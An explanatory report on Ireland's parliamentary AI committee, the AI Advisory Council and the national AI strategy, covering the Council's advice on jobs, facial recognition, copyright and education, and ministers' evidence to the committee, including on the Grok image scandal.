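# Ireland's parliamentary AI committee, the AI Advisory Council and the national AI strategy

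## What are the committee, the Advisory Council and the national AI strategy?

The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a temporary committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, whose two houses are the Dáil (lower) and the Seanad (upper). It held its first public meeting on 10 June 2025 and has 24 months from that date to examine how Ireland develops, uses and regulates AI. The national AI strategy, "AI – Here for Good", dates from July 2021. The government updated it in 2024 and followed it with a combined digital and AI strategy in 2026. The AI Advisory Council is a group of unpaid experts whom a junior minister appointed in January 2024 to advise the government.

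The enterprise department is in charge of both the Council and the strategy. It wrote the strategy's 2024 update and provides the Council's secretariat. The Council advises ministers, who answer to the Dáil. The committee is separate from this structure. Its members can question ministers and recommend changes, but they cannot direct the Council or rewrite the strategy.

Peter Burke was the senior minister at the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment when it updated the strategy. He kept the post when a new government took office in 2025 and the department became Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Dara Calleary, who set up the Council, served under Burke as Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Digital and Company Regulation. Ministers of State are junior ministers and are not full members of the cabinet. By February 2025, Niamh Smyth had taken over the digital brief. She was the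 first Minister of State with AI in her title.

### The strategy and its 2024 update

The 2021 strategy rested on three principles: a human-centred approach to applying AI, openness to innovation, and good governance to build trust. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment restated them in a 2023 progress report. The strategy's eight strands covered public trust, the economic and social uses of AI, and the skills, data and infrastructure that those uses need. It also created the post of AI Ambassador. Patricia Scanlon, the founder of a company that makes voice technology for children, took up the post in 2022.

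Calleary published the progress report in August 2023. That October, in an exchange of oral questions recorded in Dáil Éireann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he listed its main achievements: Scanlon's first year as ambassador, a forum of business advisers on digital technology, a roadmap for AI standards, and a European digital innovation hub at CeADAR, Ireland's centre for applied AI. These appointments, bodies and plans laid the groundwork for a policy, but they did not measure how far firms or public services had taken up AI. *AI strategy*, in eolas Magazine, discussed the same report and said that new rules on AI would probably force an overhaul.

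Burke and Calleary launched the overhaul, which the government calls a refresh, in November 2024. The strategy document is dated October 2024, so some accounts give that month instead. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's launch announcement, *Refreshed National AI Strategy*, gave two reasons for the refresh. ChatGPT's appearance in late 2022 had sped up the technology available to consumers and businesses, and the EU AI Act had come into force in the summer of 2024.

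The EU AI Act is the European Union's regulation on AI, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or health insurance. Most other systems carry no duties. In *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment wrote that the Act would place "few, or no, obligations on most businesses" that use AI to become more productive. This is true for a firm that uses AI for transcription, marketing or stock control, but not for one that uses it in recruitment.

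The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in Ireland and a national strategy cannot tighten or relax it. The Irish government decides how to supervise and enforce the Act, and the AI Office of Ireland now coordinates that work. Under the 2024 timetable, the Act's prohibitions were to take effect in February 2025 and the whole Act over three years.

The refresh has seven strands, with 35 actions between them.

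| Strand | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| AI and society | Support the Council; explain the safeguards on AI to the public and businesses; make AI literacy part of the national literacy strategy |
| Governance for trustworthy AI | Be a leader in implementing the EU AI Act; carry out a roadmap for AI standards; take part in international talks on governance |
| AI in Irish enterprise | Commission research on AI's effects on key sectors; run an awareness campaign for small firms; set up a regulatory sandbox; examine whether to expand CeADAR |
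| AI serving the public | Publish guidelines for the public service; run pilot projects; give staff a "safe space" to experiment with AI tools |
| Research and innovation | Create a National AI Research Nexus that brings the separate research centres under one identity |
| Education, skills and talent | Update a 2022 study of AI skills; write guidelines for teachers; expand retraining courses |
| Infrastructure | Review high-performance computing; plan for the energy needs of large users such as data centres; assess cybersecurity risks |

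The most specific of the new promises is the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test an AI product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Much of the rest is worded more loosely, with verbs like "promote", "support" and "continue". Each action is assigned to at least one named department or agency, so people know whom to ask about progress, but none has a completion date or a budget.

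According to the document, small firms with up to 50 employees could claim a digital voucher worth up to €5,000, which they could use for AI, and CeADAR had €1.9 million a year for its work as a hub. A separate digital strategy had already set a target of at least 75% take-up of AI, cloud computing and data analytics by 2030.

The department was cautious about AI's effect on jobs. It cited studies that found about a third of Irish employment was exposed to AI, and it expected AI to complement many of those jobs and replace fewer. But it acknowledged that much of the research had left out the likely effects of generative AI, which produces text and images, and said the government had asked the Council to examine the question.

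### The Council

Calleary described the plan for the Council to the Dáil in October 2023, when several hundred people had already applied to join. The Council would give expert advice and was explicitly not a representative body, so its members would not represent employers, trade unions or industries. In its original call for members, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment had expected to appoint seven to nine people. The Council had 14 members, chaired by Scanlon, when it first met in January 2024.

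The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government* has short biographies of all the council's members. They included several professors of computing and law, a former head of communications at the trade union Fórsa, a researcher on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, and employees of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. All of them served as volunteers and in a personal capacity, so they did not represent their employers, but those who worked for AI companies still had an interest in AI policy. The department seems to have relied on the breadth of the membership to balance such interests.

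By the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, the Council has three functions:

- to answer specific requests from the government for advice on emerging issues in AI;
- to draw up and carry out its own programme of advice on the issues it thinks most pressing;
- to speak to the public about AI, through interviews and events, in order to explain and promote trustworthy uses of it.

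The second function gives the Council some freedom to choose its subjects, but under the call for members it had to avoid duplicating policies already under way, particularly the national AI strategy. The third fits a little awkwardly with the other two, because a body that gives the government independent advice on AI must also build public confidence in the technology. The 2024 refresh relied on the Council for this, as one of its "trusted independent voices".

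The Council advises the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, a group of ministers that also appears in the Government of Ireland's *Cabinet Committees of the 34th Government* (2024), and individual ministers who ask for advice. It had to meet at least three times a year. The Council depends considerably on the enterprise department because a minister there chose its members and the department's digital technology and AI unit supports them. It has no staff of its own, so its independence lies in its members and their freedom to say what they think.

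The Advisory Council's initial term was two years, 2024 and 2025. During 2024 the department advertised two vacancies, one for an economist of AI and one for an engineer from a start-up or small firm. In November it published a revised list of 15 members. Two original members had left and three new ones had joined: Sean Blanchfield and Luca Marchesotti, who both run AI companies, and Jonathan Ruane, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

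The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, does not appear in any of the three functions. According to the Public Relations Institute of Ireland (PRII, 2025), the Council presented its first set of advice papers to Burke and Smyth when it finished them in early 2025, and sent them to the Taoiseach, the prime minister. The PRII does not list the Oireachtas among the recipients.

### The committee

Parliament set up its own AI committee a few months later. According to The Journal, a long row over speaking time in the Dáil had delayed all the new committees, and the parties agreed the list only in April 2025. *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees* (2025), by the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform, sets out the AI committee's terms. Seventeen of the committees it lists each follow the work of one or more government departments. The AI committee is one of two "special" committees,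 which exist for a single subject and a limited time.

Under its orders of reference, the committee is to examine Ireland's approach to AI and make recommendations. The orders list thirteen tasks, including studying the EU AI Act and other regulation, discrimination by algorithms, misinformation, job losses from automation, the supply of skills, the environmental impact of AI and Ireland's part in global governance. The committee is also to help keep Ireland "an attractive hub for AI investment and talent", so the same members have to promote the industry and examine its risks. The 2024 refresh had already given one of the tasks, developing guidelines for the use of AI in the public service, to the public expenditure department. The orders don't mention the Council or the national strategy. The committee's work on both relies on its general instruction to examine Ireland's approach and its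 power to review how ready the country is to implement AI laws and "initiatives".

Nine TDs (members of the Dáil) and five senators sit on the committee. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, the main governing parties, hold eight of the 14 seats, according to the parliament's membership list of December 2025. Committees usually mirror the parties' strength in the two houses. With this majority, the two parties can carry or block any recommendation if they vote together. The parties share out committee chairs in proportion to their seats, and this one went to Fianna Fáil. Malcolm Byrne stepped down as chair in June 2026 after an arrest on suspicion of drink-driving, The Irish Times reported in *Malcolm Byrne replaced as AI committee chair after arrest* (2026). The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, named Naoise Ó Cearúil as the new chair, according to Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas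 Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Dáil Éireann's *Standing Orders relative to Public Business* (2026), the rules of the lower house, set out what such a committee can do. The AI committee has most of the usual powers. It can take written and oral evidence, publish it, hire specialists and draft proposals for new laws. It can also require a minister to attend and discuss policy, or a planned law that the government has not yet published. The minister may decline by giving reasons in writing, and under this rule the committee can then only report the refusal to the Dáil. The same applies to those who head state bodies or other bodies that the state partly funds.

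This mildness reflects an old constitutional position. The government told Dáil Éireann (1993) that under Article 28 of the Constitution ministers "are answerable to the Dáil only and not to committees". The present rules go only a little further. A committee can make a request of a minister, who must put any refusal in writing. The rules also limit each minister to matters for which he or she is officially responsible. This limit matters a good deal for the AI strategy, because its actions are spread over many departments. Burke or Smyth can answer for the regulatory sandbox, but guidelines for public servants belong to the public expenditure department and guidelines for teachers to the education department.

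Other witnesses, such as companies and academics, normally attend by invitation. A committee can compel people to attend and hand over documents only if it has a further power under a 2013 Act, and it must apply to parliament for permission to use it, as the Houses of the Oireachtas explain in *About committees*. The AI committee's orders of reference do not include this power.

The committee must produce "regular interim reports" and a final report, which is due by June 2027. The government has to reply to a report only if the Dáil debates it. If the committee requests a debate in its report, a motion to "take note" of the report goes on the Dáil's list of business and lapses if nobody moves it within twelve months. The Dáil's Business Committee chooses which committee report to schedule for debate on alternate Thursdays, for at most two hours. In the debate, a minister has up to 15 minutes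 and must outline the government's response to the report, including its recommendations. The Dáil's rules on committees contain no other duty to reply and no deadline for a written answer.

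## What did the Advisory Council advise, and what did the committee do with it?

The Council published its main advice on 21 February 2025, four months before its members first appeared at the committee. The advice consisted of an overview report with recommendations on six themes, and three longer papers on facial recognition, the creative sector and education. In its first interim report, in December 2025, the committee adopted several of the Council's proposals, including a national system for tracking AI's effects on jobs. It also asked the government to make the Council permanent and widen its membership.

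Ministers welcomed the advice but did not commit to any of it. In the Government of Ireland's *Ireland's AI Advisory Council Report to Government* (2025), Burke promised that the government would consider the Council's views, and Smyth promised to give them "full consideration".

### The overview report

The AI Advisory Council argued in its overview that many economic forecasts may underestimate AI because they rely on historical data and assume that firms will adopt it gradually. The Council was confident that AI would widely change the structure of work, with some skills losing value and new kinds of job appearing, but it did not know how AI would affect the total demand for labour or the distribution of income. It noted that Ireland's low unemployment and early stage of adoption could hide the first signs of change. It therefore asked mainly for better measurement, through a publicly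 available "AI Observatory" that would report in real time on jobs, skills, investment, quality of life and public attitudes.

For business, the Council recommended an Irish AI Office with authority across government, which would coordinate strategy and policy in every department and set clear measures of success. This would address a weakness of the 2024 refresh, whose actions are spread over many departments. The Council wanted the regulatory sandbox, which the government had already promised, to start quickly, cover several sectors at once, and have enough staff and money to help firms outside the software industry too. It also proposed a start-up campus modelled on Station F in Paris, and panels of outside experts to speed up decisions on research funding.

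The Council said Ireland could host data centres that run finished AI models for users, although training usually takes place in specialised facilities elsewhere. Grid constraints and dependence on fossil fuels had halted the expansion of data centres, so the Council asked for an "AI Energy Council" to find bottlenecks in the grid, speed up renewable energy and start a public conversation about nuclear power. It also wanted to assure the public that data centres would never cause blackouts in homes.

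More contentiously, the Council suggested changing EU rules so that the State could share valuable public data, such as media archives and health records, preferentially with AI firms that are based in Ireland or the EU or do significant research there. It said privacy must be preserved, but did not explain how this would work for health records.

### Facial recognition

The Council completed its paper on facial recognition, the oldest of the set, in June 2024, and The Irish Times reported on it the following January in *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance* (2025). In December 2023, the government had published the outline of a bill that would let An Garda Síochána, the national police, run facial recognition on recorded images. The Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (2025) describes the outline and the police's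 argument for it, which is that they need digital tools to deal with digital crime.

The police had cited an accuracy of 99% for one facial recognition algorithm, from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *FRT Use by An Garda Síochána* (2024), the Council used the example of a full Croke Park, a Dublin stadium that holds 82,300 people, to show the differences between demographic groups that this average conceals. For a crowd of European men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm's false match rate of 0.00012 would give about 10 wrong matches. For a crowd of West African women, the rate of 0.00710 would give about 584, nearly sixty times as many.

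NIST obtained even these figures under favourable conditions, by comparing clear, posed photographs with each other. Police would often compare such a photograph with a frame from a security or body-worn camera, and the Council expected more errors there because the light is poorer, the faces are partly hidden and the people are not cooperating. It also doubted the usual safeguard of having an officer check each match, since studies had found that the software's suggestion can sway the officer's judgement.

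The Council advised against buying or deploying the technology until independent experts had tested it in conditions relevant to Irish policing. It took no position on whether the Oireachtas should legislate, but said that any law should state the permitted uses and define the image databases police could search, and that trained judges should approve each deployment. The Council softened its tone slightly in the later overview, where it "strongly" recommended independent testing before any purchase but dropped its direct advice against deployment.

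### The creative sector

Irish copyright law lets companies copy works for commercial text and data mining, which includes training AI models, unless the author has expressly reserved the right or the copying unduly harms the rightsholder. The EU directive behind the Irish law, however, lets the rightsholder reserve the right. If a novelist has transferred the rights to a publisher, it is therefore unclear which of them must make the reservation. In *The Impact of AI on Ireland's Creative Sector* (2025), the Council asked for clear guidance on how to reserve these rights.

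The Council also wanted collective licensing, in which one organisation sells licences on behalf of many creators and distributes the royalties. It drew on draft laws in Spain and France. The Spanish draft would include all creators unless they opted out, and the Council recognised that this could disadvantage independent artists and small rightsholders, who may lack the time or knowledge to protect themselves.

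The Council's most unusual recommendation was to reserve copyright for human authors and create a separate right for AI-generated works, which could last as little as five years. Irish law currently gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for it, a rule taken from a British act of 1988. The Council argued that the change would reward investment and protect artists from competing with large amounts of free material. The second argument is weaker, because owners of the new right could still give their works away or charge less than human artists do.

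The paper's other proposals included a voluntary EU dataset of cultural works, grants to help creators use AI, and a "personality right" against unauthorised imitation of a person's voice or image. The Council also suggested extending Ireland's basic income pilot for artists to creators who lose income to AI. They would need to show a measurable loss "directly attributable" to generative AI, which would be difficult for an individual to prove when the country lacks good data on AI's overall effect on creators' incomes.

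Five members drafted the paper, led by the lawyer Barry Scannell. Abeba Birhane, the Council's researcher on AI accountability, supported several of its points but did not endorse it in full.

### Education

The Council limited its education paper, *AI and Education* (2025), to generative AI because students and teachers already had access to the tools. It wrote that methods of detecting AI-generated work "do not and will not work", and that schools and colleges should therefore concentrate on teaching students to use the tools critically.

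The paper's main recommendation was for consistent guidelines across all levels of education that the authorities can update quickly. The 2024 refresh had already promised guidelines for teachers, and the Council said the urgency of writing them "cannot be overstated". The Council also wanted each institution to be free to set its own policy, even if policies then conflicted, which is in some tension with its call for consistency. Presumably the national guidelines would set common principles and leave the details to schools.

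The Council also recommended AI training for teachers at all levels, and private, secure AI tools that are free for every teacher and student. It pointed out that Irish-language schools had to choose between tools that work poorly in Irish and no tools at all.

Some of this expertise reached the education system without going through the committee. In *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning Policy Framework*, O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues (2025) thanked Council members Alan Smeaton, Barry O'Sullivan and Susan Leavy, who had all worked on the education paper.

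### The hearing of 24 June 2025

Scanlon, Ahern and Sean Blanchfield were among the Council members who appeared before the committee two weeks after its first public meeting. According to The Journal's *Calls for Government to set up watchdog to monitor job losses*, Scanlon described the risks of using AI, including bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and job losses. Scanlon also said that if Ireland failed to use AI, it could lose investment and talent, miss improvements in healthcare and education, and end up following rules written by others. Scanlon asked for the AI Observatory and warned against diluting the EU AI Act, in line with the Council's view that good regulation could attract companies to Ireland.

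Much of the questioning was about jobs. When asked which industries would lose jobs first, Blanchfield named software. He said that AI had "largely replaced" entry-level programming jobs at leading companies and that law firms were seeing something similar (The Irish Times, *AI 'could significantly increase unemployment' Oireachtas committee told*, 2025). Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, expected firms to keep people to "interrogate the outputs", though fewer of them and in different roles. Blanchfield runs an AI company, Jentic, so he knows the industry first-hand but also has a stake in it. He was describing what he had seen, and Ireland had no system for checking how widespread it was.

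Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats TD, questioned Scanlon about the future of work. Scanlon replied that even if new jobs appeared, they might be worse ones, such as gig work. She also told the committee that the State needed a tax base that could cope if people lost their jobs and didn't find new ones.

Members then asked what Ireland would lose by limiting data centres. Blanchfield replied that energy was the real constraint and that the country had already reached the limit of what it would build on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *AI involves 'arms race between nations'* (2025). He argued that with enough clean power, data centres could bring in tax revenue just when AI was displacing workers. His argument depends on data centres yielding substantial tax, but the profits from AI may go to companies based elsewhere.

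When members pressed Blanchfield on when the damage to employment would begin, he said it already had. Scanlon told them she was "not an AI advocate at all costs" but that Ireland needed to invest, set up task forces and work with other European countries. In these press accounts, members asked for detail and pressed on the timing but did not dispute the Council's main recommendations.

According to Trinity College Dublin, Ahern's evidence called for a well-resourced AI Office and a sandbox where start-ups in particular could get advice on complying with the EU AI Act and on risks such as discriminatory decisions. She also wanted the EU to revisit its Copyright Directive to deal fairly with the use of creative works in training language models. Ireland can, on its own, clear up the confusion over who reserves rights, but only the EU can change the basic permission for data mining.

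### What the committee adopted

The first interim report drew on seven public meetings and contained 85 recommendations, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. Recommendations 10 (on the AI Observatory), 14 (on copyright) and 19 (on the sandbox) match the Council's advice. The committee had also heard from other witnesses by then, so these matches do not prove that the Council persuaded it.

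Like the Council, the committee wanted a central AI Office. According to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*, the committee also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest between the State's own design and use of AI and its support for the regulators. The government planned to place the office in the enterprise department, as Ireland's single point of contact for the EU AI Act. The Council had wanted a broader role for the office, covering AI policy in every department.

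An EU agreement has since postponed the legal deadline for setting up sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to the technology firm FoxxeLabs' *Ireland's Oireachtas Committee Begins Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of AI Bill*. Ireland can still open one sooner, and the Council argued for doing so more for competitiveness than for legal compliance.

Copyright came up again at an Oireachtas hearing in February 2026. The Irish Times reported in *EU laws 'clearly inadequate' to protect creators' IP, Oireachtas committee hears* (2026) that the National Union of Journalists and NewsBrands, which represents news publishers, wanted the law to treat technology platforms as publishers. The union's representative also called for a windfall tax on the platforms. Neither proposal was in the Council's paper, which relied on licensing and new rights.

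The facial recognition paper received much less attention at the committee. Ahern had chaired the group that drafted it, but neither The Irish Times nor Trinity College Dublin mentions facial recognition in its account of the June hearing. One likely reason is that another committee, the Oireachtas Justice Committee, was responsible for the police bill and had examined it in 2024, before the AI committee existed. Biometric Update's *Report released by Justice Committee on An Garda Síochána facial recognition bill* describes concerns about the source of the image databases and loopholes that might allow live facial recognition. The government had already listed the bill for early publication when the Council's advice came out in February 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FRT use in policing 'high-risk'*.

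### The AI Observatory

The Observatory is the clearest example of a proposal passing from the Council to ministers and the committee. In February 2025 the Council proposed it as a broad public source of data. In June, Scanlon described it to the committee more narrowly, as a national system that would track AI's effects on jobs and skills "as they happen". The Council had not asked for any power over employers, although The Journal called the Observatory a watchdog.

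Smyth promised the committee in July 2025 that the government would establish the Observatory. The Journal reported that she expected it to provide data on where jobs would be lost, how many were at risk and how to reduce the losses. That would partly require forecasting, but Scanlon had told the committee that nobody could predict the pace or scale of job losses, which was why she wanted to track them. An Observatory that published only estimates of jobs at risk would repeat the kind of study that the 2024 refresh had already cited. To do what the Council wanted, the Observatory would need frequent data on hiring, pay and tasks, and some way to separate AI's effects from those of an ordinary downturn.

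Five months after Smyth's promise, the committee was still asking for the Observatory in recommendation 10. The Council said in February 2025 that it was preparing fuller advice on skills and work. In April 2026, the official list of its publications, the Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*, included no such paper.

### The committee's plans for the Council

In recommendations 9, 20 and 79, the committee asked the government to make the Council permanent, fund it, give it terms of reference, broaden its representation and include members from civil society. Some of these changes would strengthen the existing Council. With a budget, for example, it could commission research or hire its own staff, although the State would then control its income.

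Wider representation is a bigger change, because the council was set up as what the Department of Enterprise called "not a consultative or a representative forum". There is a reasonable case for that design. Members who speak only for themselves can follow the evidence and disagree openly, as Birhane did, while delegates from unions or industry would have to defend their organisations' positions. The public is also already represented by the elected members of the Oireachtas.

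But experts can overlook problems that are obvious to the people affected. The ICIF, an artists' group, asked for a seat on the Council because its members stood to lose income, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish artists appeal to Government to stop AI from profiting*. The group cited the Council's own paper for the claim that 24% of creators' income was at risk by 2028. The figure in the paper applies only to music creators and comes from a study commissioned by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies. The group's case for a seat still stands, since the Council was advising on artists' livelihoods.

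The government could appoint more people from civil society without turning the Council into a representative body. The department already lists civil society among the fields Council members come from, and the new members could serve in a personal capacity, as the professors and executives do. Reserving seats for particular organisations would be harder to reconcile with the Council's design.

### After the first two years

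The Council's initial two-year term ended around the start of 2026, but it continued to give advice. In January 2026 it responded to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which people had used to undress others, including children, in images. According to the Department of Enterprise, the Council considered Irish law strong enough to deal with the sharing of intimate images without consent, and with the production and sharing of child sexual abuse material. It recommended an EU-wide ban on using AI to generate either kind of image, to be added to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

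Ministers acted much faster than they had in 2025. The Council published the paper on Thursday 15 January (*Ireland should use EU presidency 'to ban AI tools'*, The Irish Times, 2026). By the following Monday, the government had accepted its key recommendations, including a plan to seek the ban during Ireland's EU presidency in the second half of the year (*State's EU presidency to include work on disabling non-consensual images*, The Irish Times, 2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok scandal* reported that ministers had accepted all of them. Ministers may have acted quickly because the advice was narrow, it arrived during a public outcry, and its main request needed no new Irish law.

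The committee took up the same subject on 24 February. Jeremy Godfrey, head of the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, told members that such content was already illegal but that stronger laws against the misuse of AI tools should be considered, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026). The Council also saw a gap in the law on AI tools and wanted the EU to fill it. The EU agreement that postponed the sandboxes also added a ban on generating intimate content without consent, FoxxeLabs reported. EU governments and the European Parliament negotiate such changes together, so the outcome cannot be credited to Ireland alone.

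It is unclear whether the government formally renewed the members' appointments or they stayed on without renewal. In March 2026 the enterprise department's membership page still listed the original two-year term.

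## What did the committee ask ministers about the strategy?

Niamh Smyth, the Minister of State responsible for AI, answered members' questions at the committee's main hearing on the national AI strategy on 8 July 2025. Opposition members argued that the government was promoting AI to businesses and neglecting its risks. Smyth replied that the EU AI Act protects citizens. She agreed that AI would cost jobs but could not say how many. She left a question about data centres to the energy department, and said she would have to come back to one about the treatment of workers who train Meta's AI.

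Smyth appeared again in January 2026, after the scandal over the Grok chatbot. By then she had asked her officials to explore changes to the Act.

### The hearing of 8 July 2025

According to The Journal's *Minister says Irish jobs will be lost to AI*, Smyth told the committee that she particularly wanted small and medium-sized businesses to adopt AI and understand it better. Her department was setting up an AI office to advise firms on complying with the EU AI Act. She said the office would be running in just over a year and would be well resourced.

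Sinéad Gibney, the Social Democrats TD, said these commitments were overwhelmingly about supporting businesses. She did not think the government was balancing that support against the risks of AI, including job losses, greenhouse gas emissions and misinformation. She quoted the 2024 refresh's line that the Act would place "few, or no, obligations" on most businesses that use AI. Smyth answered that the Act took a "risk-based approach" to protecting citizens. She presumably meant that most firms have few duties because most uses of AI pose little danger.

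Smyth said it would be foolish to deny that AI would displace some workers, but that Ireland had to "embrace AI". She pointed to the planned AI Observatory for figures on job losses. She still expected losses in October 2026, when she was "cautiously optimistic" about AI but said that in various areas "it won't take as many humans", according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026).

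Five days later the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service, and announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026)). Martin and Smyth could both be right, because the government decides staffing levels in the public service but not in private companies.

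Gibney also asked whether Ireland would pass AI laws of its own, and Smyth said it was too early to say. The government has since introduced the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, which sets up the national bodies that will supervise and enforce the EU AI Act. The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* reported that Smyth told the Dáil the bill neither adds to nor alters the obligations in the Act. The government could still propose other AI laws.

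The Conservative's *AI Strategy and the Potential Impact on Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), an opinion article critical of the government, describes a longer exchange on copyright. Gibney asked how the strategy dealt with AI companies that train their models on artists' work without consent. Paul Murphy, a People Before Profit TD, gave the example of Conor Kostick of the Irish Writers Union, who found that Meta had used 52 of his works, including 24 books, to train its models without his permission. Murphy asked whether such models should be allowed to operate outside the normal copyright rules, and Smyth said "No."

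That answer was clear but did not settle much, because Ireland's data mining exception lets a company train on a book without asking its author and still stay within the normal rules. Smyth also pointed to duties in the EU AI Act. From August 2025, AI providers would have to comply with copyright law and disclose their training data to regulators on request. From August 2026, software would have to be able to identify AI-generated content. These duties would do more to help writers find out about the use of their work than to prevent it.

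Smyth, a graduate of the National College of Art and Design, told members that the creative industries were her biggest concern about AI. "We don't want their work stolen, used or scraped," she said, but added that the government also had to leave room for innovation.

Gibney asked how the regulatory sandbox would handle the risks of using live personal data. Smyth had presented the sandbox as a way for firms to innovate within the law, but The Conservative does not report an answer on personal data. Several members worried that Ireland had divided enforcement of the Act among eight authorities, including the Data Protection Commission, without making any one of them ultimately responsible. The strategy had no budget for its actions, and members also asked whether regulators, universities and the creative industries would get enough money.

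Murphy's most specific question was about Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm that works for Meta. The Journal had reported that Covalen workers helping to train Meta's AI had to think like paedophiles, and to spend whole days writing prompts about suicide and self-harm so that Meta could control how its products respond. Smyth, who had not seen the article, called the practice "a very cruel way of using workers" and said it would not be acceptable in Ireland. When Murphy told her it was happening in Ireland, she said she would have to come back to him.

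It is not clear whether she did. She had meanwhile cited the Act's risk-based approach again, which barely answered the question because the Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. Employment and workplace safety law would be more relevant to people whose job is to write distressing prompts. Covalen later warned 400 workers that their jobs were at risk. Gibney said in a Social Democrats statement that many of them worked in AI annotation, the labelling of data for AI systems. Dozens of Covalen workers in her constituency were about to strike over pay and recognition of their roles.

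Murphy also pointed out that Smyth's opening statement had not mentioned the climate, although AI depends on data centres that use a lot of energy. Smyth hoped that Ireland could embrace AI and still meet its climate targets, but said the energy question "has to be answered by the energy department". The Dáil's rules allowed her to leave the question to another minister, but her own department had included the energy needs of data centres in the 2024 refresh, so she could at least have told members how that work was going. She did say that data centres had helped attract many of the companies that had come to Ireland.

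The Journal and The Conservative name only two questioners, Gibney and Murphy, both from the opposition. Before the hearing, Malcolm Byrne, the Fianna Fáil TD who then chaired the committee, said he wanted to discuss the "stringent conditions" that the EU AI Act places on AI in biometric identification, machinery, and decisions about services and benefits. IrishCentral also expected him to ask how hosting an international AI summit would fit with Ireland's EU presidency in 2026, and whether the summit would promote Ireland's approach to ethical AI. At the hearing, Smyth said the presidency was a chance to host an event like the one the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had held earlier that year.

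Another Fianna Fáil TD, Aindrias Moynihan, had asked the government in the Dáil that February how far it had got with implementing the strategy and whether the strategy would keep up with the technology, according to the Dáil record. Smyth promised to refresh the strategy periodically. Unlike Moynihan, Gibney and Murphy were asking whether the strategy had the right aims.

### Did the government favour business?

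The committee returned to Gibney's complaint in its first interim report in December 2025. Members noted that 22 of the 25 AI commitments in the Programme for Government, the coalition's agreed plan for its term, came under an economic theme.

This proportion is striking but rough. It counts a minor grant and a major reform equally, and a commitment listed under the economy may still protect the public. It also comes from the new coalition's 2025 plan, not the 2024 refresh, which the previous government wrote. The economic emphasis was not new, however. The 2020 programme mentioned AI only once, in a promise to "further develop Ireland's leadership in new digital technologies", according to eolas Magazine's *AI’s growing importance in the Government’s plans*.

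The refresh was more balanced, with two of its seven strands about society and trustworthy governance. Smyth had also told the Dáil in February 2025 that public trust and guardrails were a priority. The day before, in *Statement by the Minister for Trade Promotion, AI and Digital Transformation* (2025), she had said her job was to help firms, the economy and wider society get the most out of AI.

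Most of the refresh's protections came from EU law, which Ireland had to implement anyway. The support for business was the government's own choice and was more tangible, with vouchers for small firms and annual funding for CeADAR. This imbalance is partly defensible, because Ireland cannot change the EU's rules on its own, so a national strategy will naturally have more about what a national government controls, such as grants, training and research.

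Smyth's reply about the risk-based approach left out two of the three risks Gibney had named. The Act has some rules relevant to misinformation, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, but it does little about job losses or data centre emissions. Ireland can act on both through its own policies on tax, welfare, retraining, planning and energy. The criticism was a fair description of the minister's priorities at the hearing, but it was less fair to the refresh as a whole.

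### Other appearances by ministers and officials

Smyth's second appearance, on 27 January 2026, was about the Grok scandal. Darren O'Rourke, a Sinn Féin TD, questioned her about the government's response. According to RTÉ's *X failed to conduct adequate 'risk assessment' on Grok, cttee told*, she told him that "in an ideal world" she would like to be able to shut the service down immediately in such a crisis, and that even one more day was too long. She assumed X had not properly assessed the risks, but did not want to pre-empt the European Commission's investigation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would gather evidence and share it with the Commission.

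Smyth, who had already met X, told members that the company had conceded that people were using the app inappropriately, but that it would be going too far to say it had apologised. Murphy said that X had misled her about disabling Grok's "nudification" function. The Irish Examiner's *TD tells AI minister X has 'lied' to her* reported that someone in his office had just used Grok, with his consent, to produce undressed images of him. He asked what she would do now that she knew. Although this was a single attempt, it cast doubt on an assurance that the function was off everywhere.

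The hearing also exposed a weakness in Smyth's position of the previous July, when she had relied on the EU AI Act to protect citizens. She had now asked her officials to talk to the Commission about amending the Act "to provide protections". This was already government policy, because ministers had accepted the Council's proposal for an EU-wide ban.

Shutting down Grok would not have solved the wider problem. Alex Cooney, who runs the online safety charity CyberSafeKids, said that similar apps and websites were still freely available to people of any age. Her charity was due to brief TDs and senators separately about these apps and websites.

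Two officials, Barry Lowry and Marianne Cassidy, also gave evidence to the committee on 14 October 2025 about AI in the public service, which is the responsibility of the public expenditure department. Officials can explain how a policy works, but ministers are politically accountable for it.

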